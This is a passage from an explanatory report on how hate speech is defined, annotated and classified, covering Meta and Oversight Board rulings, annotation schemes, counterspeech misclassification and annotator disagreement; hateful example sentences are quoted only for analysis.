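The Board recommended reversing the default, so that Meta would treat "immigrants are gang rapists" as a generalisation unless the writer clearly limited it to less than half of the group. Meta declined in a June 2025 update to its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), saying that the change would probably restrict legitimate speech and could mean unduly expecting users to explain their positions. Both defaults lead to predictable errors. Meta's leaves up sweeping attacks that don't include "all" or "most", words people rarely use when they generalise, while the Board's would remove some clumsy complaints about a few individuals.

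Whether a sentence counts as discriminatory also depends on the accusation and the grammar. Meta protects migrants only from the most severe attacks, so it allows the claim that most migrants are thieves but prohibits the claim that most are rapists. According to the Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), Meta's guidance has also allowed statements about behaviour since January 2025, even when they cover a whole group. A user may therefore write that members of a religion "kill" but may not call them "killers", although few readers would notice a difference in meaning.

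### Criticism of a policy, a belief or an institution

"This town can't take any more refugees" could come from a councillor worried about a shortage of school places, or from someone who thinks refugees make bad neighbours. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues, 2020) quotes a commenter on a Maltese news site who similarly thought that Malta "has not got the room to keep receiving these people". The paper argues that "these people" divides an "us" who belong from a "them" who don't. That is plausible, but the phrase is weak evidence, since people also say "these people" to avoid repeating "migrants".

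Criticism of a religion is ambiguous in the same way. "Islam has no place in our schools" may be an argument for secular lessons or a wish to keep Muslim children out. Criticism of an institution often has a clearer target. One Maltese commenter complained that church and state were not truly separate. Assimakopoulos and colleagues don't count this as hate speech because Maltese law doesn't protect the church as a group.

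Meta's policy generally allows attacks on concepts and institutions, so it permits a wide range of arguments about immigration. The Oversight Board considered a meme in which a Polish party attacked the European Union's migration pact and used a racial slur for a Black man. A majority wanted the meme removed but noted that Meta's rules would have permitted it without the slur. In another case, the Board agreed with Meta's decision to leave up a video in which the French politician Éric Zemmour discusses demographic change in Europe and Africa, because it contained no direct attack on people. But the Board asked Meta to clarify how it distinguishes discussion of immigration from hateful conspiracy theories. A rule against direct attacks is hard to apply to such theories, because a writer can present one as a remark about birth rates.

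### Statistics that insinuate

Whether a sentence about a group is discriminatory can depend on its context. "Last year, 40% of the people arrested here for shoplifting were foreign nationals" is informative in a police report, but as a reply to someone who has just announced that a Syrian family is moving in next door, it suggests that the family will steal.

Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't support that suggestion. Suppose the police arrested 100 people, and the town has 10,000 foreign residents and 40,000 others. Then they arrested 0.4% of foreign residents and 0.15% of other residents. The rate is higher for foreign residents, but 99.6% of them were not arrested. The reply makes it easy to confuse the share of shoplifters who are foreign with the share of foreigners who shoplift.

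Fact-checking alone can't resolve such cases. Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026), in *When Hate Meets Facts*, point out that hateful messages may contain false claims or use true ones misleadingly. They studied 227 hateful arguments from a white supremacist forum and 294 harmless messages, and labelled whether each factual claim was important enough to check. When they gave these labels to language models of different sizes, the large models' macro-F1 for detecting hate speech (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless messages) rose by 0.154 on average. The labels don't indicate whether a writer has used a true claim to mislead, so the improvement doesn't show that the models recognised insinuation.

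The German post about "gang rape specialists" also gave, in small print, the web address of an article on the German parliament's site titled "Non-German suspects in gang rapes". The minority on the Board noted that the article discusses why immigrants may be over-represented in the statistics, and thought that citing it counted against reading the post as an attack on most immigrants. The majority replied that the post contained only the article's title, which implies that the suspects are generally foreign. The majority's argument is more convincing, because readers couldn't click on the address and few would have typed it in.

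### An insult to one person or an attack on a group

A man looks out of his window and writes, "Of course she parked across two spaces." The words "of course" show that he expected bad parking, but not why. He may be talking about the driver herself if he has lived next door to her for ten years, but if he has never seen her before, he is probably talking about women.

Platforms often have a separate policy for personal abuse, so a system that classifies attacks on women as personal insults will miss some hate speech.

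Pictures raise the same question, because an image of a person can represent an individual or a type. In July 2024, an attacker killed three girls in the English town of Southport, and false rumours spread that he was a Muslim asylum seeker. Two days later, a Facebook user shared an image, probably AI-generated, of four bearded Muslim men chasing a crying toddler past the Houses of Parliament, one of them holding a knife. Meta interpreted the image as a statement about specific people, the man or men falsely accused of the attack. The Oversight Board thought the men stood for Muslims in general, and the details of the image strongly support its view. The picture showed London rather than Southport, four attackers rather than one, and a small boy rather than three girls, as well as a plane flying towards Big Ben, which recalls the attacks of 11 September 2001.

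### Irony and praise

A friend of a gay couple might write "Great, a gay couple at number 12. There goes the neighbourhood" to make fun of prejudiced neighbours, and a prejudiced neighbour might write it in earnest. A reader can't tell which without knowing what the writer thinks of gay people, which the text doesn't show.

Praise can also depend on a stereotype. A patient might say "Women are just naturally better at looking after people" to thank her nurses, and a manager might say it as a reason for giving a female engineer the job of organising the office party. The sentence contains no hostile words, so a classifier trained mainly on insults is likely to miss the stereotype.

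### Writing the implication down

Labeling a sentence "hateful" or "not hateful" doesn't show what the annotator thought it implied. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues asked their annotators to write out the implication. They collected 44,671 English posts from Twitter, Reddit forums for offensive jokes, sites used by white supremacists and a collection of possible microaggressions, which are subtle and often unintended slights. Three crowd workers judged each post by answering the questions in the table.

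| Question | Possible answers | Agreement between pairs of workers | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the post offend anyone? | Yes, maybe, no | 76% | 0.51 |
| Did the writer intend to offend? | Yes, probably, probably not, no | 75% | 0.46 |
| Is it lewd? | Yes, maybe, no | 94% | 0.62 |
| Does it target a group, or only an individual? | Group, individual | 74% | 0.48 |
| Which group? | Free text, with suggestions | 80% | 0.50 |
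| Does the writer seem to belong to that group? | Yes, maybe, no | 94% | 0.17 |

For each group they identified, the workers also wrote two to four stereotypes that the post conveyed, in simple patterns such as "women are" followed by an adjective. This produced about 34,000 pairings of a group with an implied statement. In one post, a user complained of being unable to pronounce Korean artists' names. Workers marked the post as offensive but not intentionally so, and wrote that it implied Koreans have weird names. A yes/no label would not have separated offence from intent. For a joke about Black people and drugs, the implied statements ranged from taking drugs to killing people, so annotators who agree that a post is offensive may still have different implications in mind.

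Average agreement was 82.4%, with an alpha of 0.45. The percentage overstates agreement. Workers reached 94% on whether the writer belonged to the group, but they answered "yes" only about 5% of the time, so they would have agreed on most posts by chance, and alpha was just 0.17. On offence, intent and whether the post targeted a group, about a quarter of the paired answers differed. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues note that an earlier study of toxic language had an alpha of only 0.22. Their detailed questions may have improved agreement, but their posts were also different, and some from joke forums and white supremacist sites were probably easy to judge.

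The researchers then trained two early language models, GPT and GPT-2, to answer the same questions. On new posts, the best system had an F1 of 0.79 for recognising offensive posts and 0.70 for recognising posts that targeted a group, but it was poor at stating what a post implied. A model can therefore learn which posts people find offensive without being able to explain why.

#### Grades of discrimination in Maltese comments

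Assimakopoulos and colleagues avoided the words "hate speech" in their questions to annotators. They had studied comments on Maltese news sites and concluded that annotators have different thresholds for hate speech, so asking them directly whether a comment qualifies mostly measures each person's threshold. They designed a new annotation scheme for the MaNeCo corpus, which contains more than 2.5 million comments from the *Times of Malta*, including about 380,000 that moderators had deleted.

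Annotators first decide whether a comment expresses a positive, negative or neutral attitude. If it is negative, they say whether it targets an individual or a group and, for an individual, whether it does so because that person belongs to a group. They then select one or more of seven ways the comment expresses the attitude: derogatory term, generalisation, insult, sarcasm, stereotyping, suggestion and threat. If the comment makes a suggestion, they say whether it calls for violence. The researchers use these answers to place the comment on a four-point scale from the sociologist Anthony Cortese.

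| Grade | Example | Answers that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional discrimination | Using an outdated word such as "coloured" | No suggestion or threat, and few annotators notice the discrimination |
| Conscious discrimination | Describing migrants as "invaders" | No suggestion or threat, but more annotators notice |
| Incitement to discriminatory hatred | Claiming that migrants bring contagious diseases | A non-violent suggestion |
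| Incitement to discriminatory violence | Proposing that members of a group be executed | A threat or a violent suggestion |

A platform or court can then choose the grade at which its definition of hate speech begins. Assimakopoulos and colleagues think most current laws cover only the last two grades.

In a small trial, 12 people labelled 15 comments as hate speech or not, using the definition in Maltese criminal law, and another 12 answered the new questions about the same comments. The second group's answers counted as a hate speech label if they described the comment as negative, targeting a minority and containing a suggestion or threat. With the questions, agreement rose from 76.8% to 84.6%, and Fleiss' kappa from 0.54 to 0.69. Randolph's kappa, which calculates chance agreement differently, rose from 0.48 to 0.58.

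With so few comments, the improvement is only suggestive. Higher agreement also doesn't show that the labels are better. Cortese's example, a claim that migrants bring diseases, should count as incitement to hatred, but an annotator could easily mark it as stereotyping rather than as a suggestion. The scheme would then grade it too low, and the annotators might all agree on that grade.

Annotators answering these questions can still interpret the same comment differently. They may disagree about whether "This town can't take any more refugees" is about refugees or school places, and only those who think it is about refugees will mark them as the target. The scheme shows where annotators disagree. In the trial, they agreed fairly well on attitudes and targets, but much less on how comments expressed those attitudes. Some also felt tempted to mark comments as negative because they disagreed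 with them.

Some comments are too ambiguous for any set of questions to settle whether they are discriminatory. One article was about a Nigerian woman who was trying to bring one of her children to Malta. A reader commented below it, asking the authorities to let the woman "unite with her daughter in Nigeria". The reader may have wanted Malta to admit the daughter or to deport the mother.

Both schemes can also miss stereotypes phrased as praise. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues asked about groups only if a worker found a post potentially offensive, and the MaNeCo questions about targets apply only to negative comments. An annotator who takes the remark about women being natural carers as a compliment would not reach the questions about stereotypes.

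#### Datasets of implicit hate

Other researchers have collected hateful texts without obvious hateful words. Two widely used collections are Latent Hatred (ElSherief et al., 2021) and ToxiGen (Hartvigsen et al., 2022). According to *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026), ToxiGen contains about 274,000 short texts, balanced between toxic and harmless. More than 98% of the toxic texts are implicit. Human annotators labelled only 8,960 of the 274,000.

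Gajewska and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model since superseded, on 600 of these human-labelled texts, 100 about each of six groups. With ordinary prompts, it detected only 42% to 59% of the hateful ones. Recognising some implicit hate requires historical knowledge. For example, a wish for America to see "a return to how things were in the South before" sounds nostalgic unless the reader thinks of slavery and racial segregation.

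Ocampo and colleagues criticise both datasets and the one by Sap, Gabriel and colleagues. They say many of the texts are short and explicit after all, and the implicit ones are often brief or coded and rarely give reasons. A model could do well on these datasets and still fail on a long argument in which each sentence is defensible but the conclusion is hateful.

### Quotation and counterspeech

Counterspeech answers or opposes hate speech, and it often has to repeat what it opposes. One reply in a collection of such texts begins, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". The writer mentions the slander to reject it, but a classifier may flag the reply because it contains the words "Jews are born greedy".

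*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. The researchers took hateful statements, each with an expert-written reply, and checked that the replies mentioned the original claims. They then tested several systems that newer models have since overtaken.

| System | Counterspeech wrongly flagged as hate | Hate speech missed |
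|---|---|---|
| Perspective, identity attack score | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

The language models did better than Perspective on both measures. But when the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each text used or mentioned hateful language, it misclassified 20% of the replies as uses. They also tested replies to misinformation, such as false claims about vaccines. Across hateful language and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misclassified as uses and 4.5% of those it had classified correctly. This suggests that mistaking mentions for uses causes some false positives, although a hard-to-understand reply might also cause both errors independently.

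Quotation marks didn't seem to help GPT-4, which flagged 28.6% of the replies to hate speech that contained them (2 of 7) and 7.2% of those that didn't (6 of 83). With so few replies containing quotation marks, the difference could be chance, but the replies to misinformation showed the same pattern, at 25.0% and 9.8%. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote word for word tend to quote harsher language.

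The errors also varied by group. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of replies defending Jewish people, 4.8% of those defending Muslims and 0.8% of those defending migrants. Each group had a different set of replies, so the gap may come from the slanders the replies repeated rather than from the groups' names.

#### Teaching the distinction

Gligorić and colleagues then gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention and told it that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful. They added worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, deciding whether the language was used or mentioned before classifying the text. The false positive rate on counterspeech fell from 8.89% to 1.55%, while the share of real hate speech that GPT-4 caught fell from 80.00% to 77.61%. Examples alone reduced false positives to 5.02%, and the definition and instruction alone reduced them to 5.41%.

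Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common such replies are. The method would wrongly flag about 73 fewer of every thousand replies, but miss about 24 more of every thousand hateful posts. It would therefore reduce total errors if there were at least one reply for every three hateful posts. A platform might still reject it if it considered a missed attack much worse than a deleted reply. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the original rate appears to come from only 8 wrongly flagged replies out of 90.

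The replies were also unusually clear, because experts wrote them to refute a claim. Many people on social media repeat a hateful sentence and add only "seriously?" or an emoji. Others hide their own views behind a quotation, as in "I'm not saying refugees are dirty, I'm just telling you what my neighbours think." Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can hide their intentions this way, and that protecting counterspeech could let through hateful posts written to resemble it. A system therefore has to recognise a quotation and work out what the writer thinks of the quoted words.

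### Testimony about racism

People who describe racism they have experienced may quote an insult, but they often don't. "My white neighbours called the police on me again" contains no slur, but a crude classifier could mistake it for an attack on white people because it names a racial group and accuses some of its members of wrongdoing.

In a 2024 study, researchers examined real posts from a social network for neighbours. Human users and five widely used moderation algorithms, including the most recent language models at the time, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who merely saw such posts being suppressed came to think worse of the community and their place in it.

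The human results show that people also flag posts that report racism, so software that confuses reporting racism with expressing it is only part of the problem. A neighbour may understand that a post reports racism and still not want to read about it on a local network. A classifier trained on user reports will learn that preference too. Rewording the guidelines reduced this kind of flagging among people across the political spectrum, which suggests that some of it came from how they understood the rules.

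Researchers have built a dataset that separates subtle racist remarks from Black users' recollections of them, and trained a classifier on it to tell them apart. A classifier trained only on hateful and harmless posts may not learn this distinction, because a description of discrimination can use most of the same words as the discriminatory remark.

### The faked video about refugees

In 2026, Meta and the Oversight Board reached opposite decisions about a sentence that combined several of these ambiguities. In November 2025, a Facebook user had posted an apparently AI-generated video that seemed to show a Labour councillor in Scotland. The fake councillor says that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women", because white people do that too. The real councillor and another person reported the video. Meta's systems didn't prioritise it for human review, and it stayed up even after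 both appealed.

Meta reviewed the video again when the Board took up the case. According to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the company decided that the video made a claim about the actions of "some refugees" and didn't equate all or most refugees with criminals. The video also seemed to Meta to be meant as humor, but the company gave this as a reason for not adding an AI label, not as part of its hate speech decision.

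On 17 September 2026, the Oversight Board ordered the removal of an AI video that faked a UK councillor's views on immigration (*AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, 2026). The majority found that the video accused refugees as an entire group of serious crime and predatory sexual behaviour. A minority thought it attacked the councillor's supposed views, not all or most refugees, and that political speech should be harder to remove.

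The wording supports both sides. "They" refers to the refugees whom the councillor welcomes, without limiting which ones, and this favours the majority. But "white people do that too" can only sensibly mean that some white people do, which suggests reading the claim about refugees the same way, and this favours Meta. Because the sentence is so unclear, the result depends heavily on the default, and Meta had declined the year before to adopt the one the Board recommended.

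The minority was probably right that the councillor was the main target. The person who made the video invented a quotation to ridicule the councillor, not to welcome refugees. But the ridicule works only if viewers accept that refugees are a sexual threat to local women. A post can attack a politician by demeaning a group, so its framing can be discriminatory even when the politician is the target.

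Even if the sentence refers only to some refugees, as Meta interprets it, it presents rape as the obvious consequence of welcoming them. This portrays refugees as threatening, which is enough to meet the definition of discriminatory framing. Meta's rule covers only posts that accuse more than half of the group, so a sentence can be discriminatory and still be allowed. Two annotators could therefore agree on what the video means but give opposite labels if one is asked whether it demeans refugees and the other whether it breaks Meta's policy.

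## Why do annotators disagree, and whose judgment should the label record?

Annotators also disagree when they answer the same question about the same post. Most classifiers learn from one label per post, so researchers usually combine the annotators' answers by majority vote. This works well if the outvoted annotators made mistakes, but badly if they understood something the others missed.

### Carelessness, ambiguity and values

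Suppose five people judge whether the comment "Typical, they always get the flat" is hateful. One ticks "not hateful" without reading it, because the job pays per comment. Another reads it carefully but can't tell whether "they" means a rival couple or an ethnic group. The other three recognise a common complaint about Somali families. Two of them find it hateful, and the third thinks it is a fair criticism of housing policy.

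The careless answer should be thrown out, and the puzzled annotator needs to see the rest of the conversation. More information may not settle the dispute among the other three, because they already agree on what the comment means.

Random inconsistency is common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some were probably careless, while others may have wavered over hard cases. If a person calls a post hateful with probability p each time they see it, the chance that two of their answers differ is 2p(1 − p), and the chance is the same for two people who share that probability. Annotators could therefore disagree with each other a quarter of the time without any lasting difference of opinion.

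Researchers often include test questions to catch careless annotators, but these can also exclude people with unusual opinions. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) excluded 371 of 1,228 participants, mainly based on their responses to three test posts. Two were explicit calls for violence. The third stated that over 99% of Syrian refugees admitted to Britain in 2017 were Muslims, and participants had to label it "not hateful". Someone who read the post carefully but took the statistic as a warning about Muslims would have failed the test.

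### How to tell ambiguity from disagreement

A three-to-two vote doesn't show whether the annotators were unsure or firmly disagreed. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) separated the two cases by asking each annotator for a range of acceptable toxicity ratings instead of a single rating. A wide range suggests that the annotator is unsure, while narrow ranges that are far apart suggest that the annotators are sure but disagree.

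Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges. To measure disagreement, Chen and Zhang calculate how much of one annotator's range overlaps another's, then subtract the overlap expected by chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected overlap equals the width of the other annotator's range. For two annotators, A and B:

Agreement of A with B = (share of A's range that overlaps B's) − (width of B's range)

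They average this over the annotators and reverse the sign, so a higher score means more disagreement. The ranges in this table are invented.

| Situation | Annotator A | Annotator B | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsure | 0.2–0.8 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Both sure, opposite opinions | 0.1–0.3 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both sure, same opinion | 0.7–0.9 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

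Chen and Zhang tested a remedy for each problem on 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Five crowd workers rated each comment, and then new workers rated the same comments. Some of the new workers also saw the message each comment replied to. Others received five guidelines that another group had written after discussing their disagreements. One guideline was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic."

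Seeing the earlier message reduced ambiguity by 25.7% in the most ambiguous tenth of comments. The guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% in the most disputed tenth. The earlier message had no significant effect on disagreement, nor did the guidelines on ambiguity, which suggests that the measures of ambiguity and disagreement capture different things.

The evidence is weak, because a tenth of 50 comments is only five. Comments chosen for extreme scores also tend to score less extremely the next time, whatever the researchers do. Across all 50 comments, matching the remedy to each comment's scores brought no significant improvement. When every comment came with context, average disagreement rose slightly, though not significantly by the study's standard. Chen and Zhang suggest that context may have revealed new disagreements about what counts as toxic.

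A guideline about policies and people requires every annotator to apply the same opinion, but it doesn't show that those who thought otherwise were wrong. The disagreement score also can't distinguish a clash of values from confusion about the instructions.

### Social stereotypes in labels and errors

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues examined whether annotators' stereotypes about the group mentioned in a post could explain some of their disagreement. They used the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by at least three of 18 trained research assistants. They measured disagreement on a post as the share of annotator pairs who gave it different labels, so a two-to-one split scores 0.67. Disagreement averaged 0.30 for posts that named a social group and 0.13 for other posts.

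The gap doesn't prove that naming a group causes disagreement. Posts that the majority labelled hateful averaged 0.50, compared with 0.13 for the rest, and posts that name a group are probably more often hateful or close to it. Among the hateful posts, annotators agreed more when the post named a group, perhaps because an attack on a named group fits the definition of hate speech more clearly.

In another study, researchers measured stereotypes directly. The 857 American adults who passed the test questions, about half Democrats and half Republicans, rated typical members of eight groups for friendliness, helpfulness, violence and intelligence. They then labelled 56 disputed Gab posts, seven about each group. Each extra point for a group's intelligence, on an eight-point scale, was associated with 3% more hate labels on posts about that group and about 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other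 participants. Ratings on the other three traits, combined as "warmth", had no significant effect.

The effect on hate labels is small. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top corresponds to about 23% more hate labels, which is less than one extra post for someone who would otherwise label three of the seven posts hateful. The effects were weaker but still present when the researchers included people who had failed the test questions.

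They then trained a classifier on the Gab labels 100 times, each time using a different random 80% of the posts and testing it on the rest. This time they estimated stereotypes by measuring how closely each group's name was associated with words for warmth and competence in a statistical model of word meanings built from Wikipedia. The classifier made more false positives and false negatives on posts about groups with low scores. A one-point higher competence score was associated with about 20% fewer false positives and 10% fewer false negatives.

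Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues conclude that classifiers learn human stereotypes from their training labels, but the experiment shows only a correlation. Groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent may also be attacked more often, so some of the false positives could come from a shortage of harmless posts about them. A better test would train one classifier on labels from people who hold a stereotype and another on labels from people who don't. The classifier was also weak, with an F1 of 0.48. The researchers counted its errors against the majority label, so they couldn't detect cases where the majority was wrong.

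### Annotators' politics and identities

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) links labels to annotators' beliefs. It found that conservative annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, according to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026). *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) cites the same paper as evidence that annotators' attitudes towards racism affect how they label racist language. The political mix of an annotator pool can therefore influence which posts a classifier learns to flag.

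Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, tested whether annotators' identities affect their labels. They recruited three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of the same 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments were sampled because they mentioned African Americans, and a third because they mentioned LGBTQ people. In the table, a figure above 1 means a pool was more likely than the control pool to apply the label.

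| Label | Odds for the LGBTQ pool, relative to control | Odds for the African American pool, relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

These average differences are mostly small, partly because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Four of the five control raters marked "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters but none of the control raters marked as toxic a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour. A classifier trained only on the control pool's labels could learn both of the control raters' errors.

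On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating from each specialised pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those with identical averages. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend using specialised pools for comments that mention a group. But the researchers chose about two-thirds of all the comments because they mentioned one of the two groups, so 71% is only slightly above the expected share. With just five raters per pool, some differences would also arise by chance, and the study had no second control pool to measure how many.

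The researchers trained a classifier on each pool's labels. On HateCheck, the LGBTQ pool's classifier had the highest AUC, at 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the control pool's and 0.71 for the African American pool's. The order was reversed on ordinary news comments, where the African American pool's classifier scored 0.91, the control pool's 0.90 and the LGBTQ pool's 0.87. General crowd workers had labeled those comments, so classifiers scored higher there when they agreed more with those workers.

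### How a majority vote can erase a minority's judgment

Suppose 80% of a group's members find a sentence about them offensive, but only 20% of other people do. Members make up 10% of the annotator pool. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator finds the sentence offensive is

(0.10 × 0.80) + (0.90 × 0.20) = 0.26

The sentence is labeled offensive if at least three of five annotators find it so. This happens about 11% of the time with random annotators and about 94% of the time with members of the group.

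Hiring more annotators at random makes the problem worse. With 25 of them, the chance of an "offensive" label falls to about 0.5%, because a larger sample reflects the overall pool more reliably, and 74% of the pool doesn't find the sentence offensive. Changing who sits on a five-person panel has a much larger effect:

| Group members on the panel | Chance of an "offensive" label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
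| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 5 | 94% |

Nobody in this example is careless or confused, so neither test questions nor extra context would change the outcome.

### Four ways to choose the label

Trained annotators can apply a written standard regardless of their own opinions. Users can then read the standard and argue that an annotator applied it wrongly, which is hard to do with a stranger's personal impression. A platform that has published a policy also needs labels that match it. But someone still has to decide how the standard applies to the example sentence, and the people who write it could overlook the group's view just as a majority vote does. Training doesn't remove disagreement. The Gab annotators had a manual and in-person training, yet their Fleiss' kappa was 0.23. An alternative statistic that adjusts for the rarity of hateful posts was 0.67, so they agreed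 more than kappa suggests, but still far from perfectly.

**Every annotator's view.** Researchers can instead keep every vote, an approach that Röttger and colleagues called descriptive when they contrasted it with the written standard in 2022. The sentence in the example would be recorded as offensive to 26% of annotators rather than as "not offensive". This keeps careless votes along with thoughtful ones, and a platform must still decide what to do with a post that offends 26% of people. The percentage also doesn't show that most members of the group object, because they supply only 8 of the 26 points. To show that, the dataset must record who gave each answer.

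**Priority for the targeted group**

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue that members of a targeted group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms them, because they are most affected and likely to have relevant experience. But recruiting members of every targeted group for every post is rarely practical, so Fleisig and colleagues built a system to predict how members would rate a post. One model identifies the group a post targets. Another takes the text and a description of an annotator, including demographic traits and answers about online experiences, and predicts that person's rating from 0 (not offensive) to 4 (very offensive).

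The system's average error in predicting group members' mean rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. It also better predicted how much members would disagree with each other. It was weaker at identifying which groups a post targeted. In a check of 100 posts, it named exactly the right groups for 58% and was at least partly right for 81%. When it picks the wrong group, it predicts the wrong people's ratings, however accurately. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using it to find posts where the targeted group may disagree with the majority, and having people review those posts.

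*Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) lets an operator decide whose opinions count by specifying a jury's demographic make-up. The system predicts each juror's vote and reports the verdict and the spread of votes. This shows a choice that a majority vote hides. But the choice can decide the result, as the table of panels shows, and an operator could pick the jury that gives the verdict they want. Fleisig and colleagues add that an operator may not recognise which group a post targets, and may choose jurors in line with their own opinions.

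### How well can models predict the missing opinions?

Predicted juries and predicted group ratings are useful only if information about annotators improves the predictions. A 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues found no improvement when a model grouped annotators by one demographic trait at a time. Zhang and Çöltekin used some of the same data and found an improvement when they combined traits such as education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality. Their best model predicted individual hate speech labels with an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the best text-only model. For toxicity, the figures were 0.65 and 0.54.

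The comparison probably exaggerates the value of the traits. One of the text-only models learned only from majority labels, but the researchers tested it on individual annotators' labels. The other needed a separate component for each of more than 2,000 annotators, most of whom had labelled few posts.

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, made a fairer comparison by training the same classifier on individual annotators' labels with and without the annotators' demographic traits. They split a large hate speech dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 ways, always testing on annotators the classifier hadn't seen. Traits tended to help most when annotators mostly agreed about the training comments and often disagreed about the test comments. Larger training sets helped too, as did keeping "unclear" as a possible answer.

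Even then, the gains were modest. With one modelling method, adding annotators' traits raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.660 on a favourable division of the data and made no difference on an unfavourable one. Shuffling the traits among annotators on the favourable division removed the gain, so it depended on matching annotators with their own traits. Cai and Zafarani also built a model that uses traits mainly when the text alone gives an uncertain prediction. It raised the AUC by at most 0.003 on the large dataset and by up to 0.042 on a smaller one selected for disputed comments. Traits could make predictions worse on comments that annotators had judged unanimously.

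Part of the larger gain may have come from recognising individual annotators. In the smaller dataset, the same annotators appeared in both the training and test sets, as they did in Zhang and Çöltekin's experiments. A full set of traits can identify a person almost as well as a name. In Fleisig and colleagues' data, fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator. A model might therefore learn how one retired Catholic teacher labels text, but appear to have learned how retired Catholic teachers in general do.

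Results from the jury system also suggest that annotators' individual records are more informative than their group traits. On the same data, the system's average error was 0.81 points with annotators' demographic traits as input, and 0.61 when the input also identified each annotator.

Models that predict individual annotators' ratings don't work equally well for everyone. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 methods that learn from people's past ratings, not their demographic traits, on 46 English datasets covering hate speech, politeness, emotion and other subjects. Predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed more with others. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement added about 0.025 to the normalised squared error, equivalent to a squared error of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The number of ratings a person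 had supplied made no significant difference.

Some of those annotators may have been careless, since random answers are also unpopular and hard to predict. But the result is still a reason to be cautious about using predictions in place of a minority's real votes. These methods are least accurate for people with unpopular opinions, who are the same people a majority vote leaves out.

### Does a group have one view?

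Giving priority to a targeted group's judgment assumes that its members largely agree. In the invented example, 20% of members do not find the sentence offensive, yet a majority vote among five members labels it offensive 94% of the time. A members-only vote can override a minority within the group, just as a general vote overrides the group.

Real groups can be much more divided than that. Community members who judged reclaimed slurs for the IYKYK corpus agreed little better than chance on some questions. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern in a group describes each of its members. Fleisig and colleagues warn that their own system could attribute one opinion to a whole group, and say such models should not replace recruiting more diverse annotators.

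Prabhakaran and colleagues propose a way to check whether a group has a distinct view before relying on it:

Group association index = (agreement within the group) ÷ (agreement between the group and everyone else)

A value of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. To test whether a higher value could be due to chance, the researchers randomly reassign the annotators' demographic profiles many times and count how often the shuffled groups score as high.

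A group can pass this test even if its members often disagree with each other. If agreement is 0.36 within the group and 0.30 with outsiders, the index is 1.2, but 0.36 is still low. The relevant group may also be narrower than the one researchers had in mind. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite a study of chatbot safety ratings that found no substantial differences by race or gender alone, but found differences between combinations of the two. A panel of "women" or "Black people" could miss a view common among Black women.

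Some posts also concern more than one group. Fleisig and colleagues note that their approach has difficulty with text that says members of one group have hurt another. If a Black woman writes that her white neighbours keep calling the police on her, a rule that gives priority to the targeted group could lead a platform to ask white annotators whether her account is offensive. If the platform kept each annotator's answer and relevant background, it could see whether Black and white annotators disagree about the post, but it would still need a written rule to decide whether the post stays up.

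## Do language models judge every group by the same standard?

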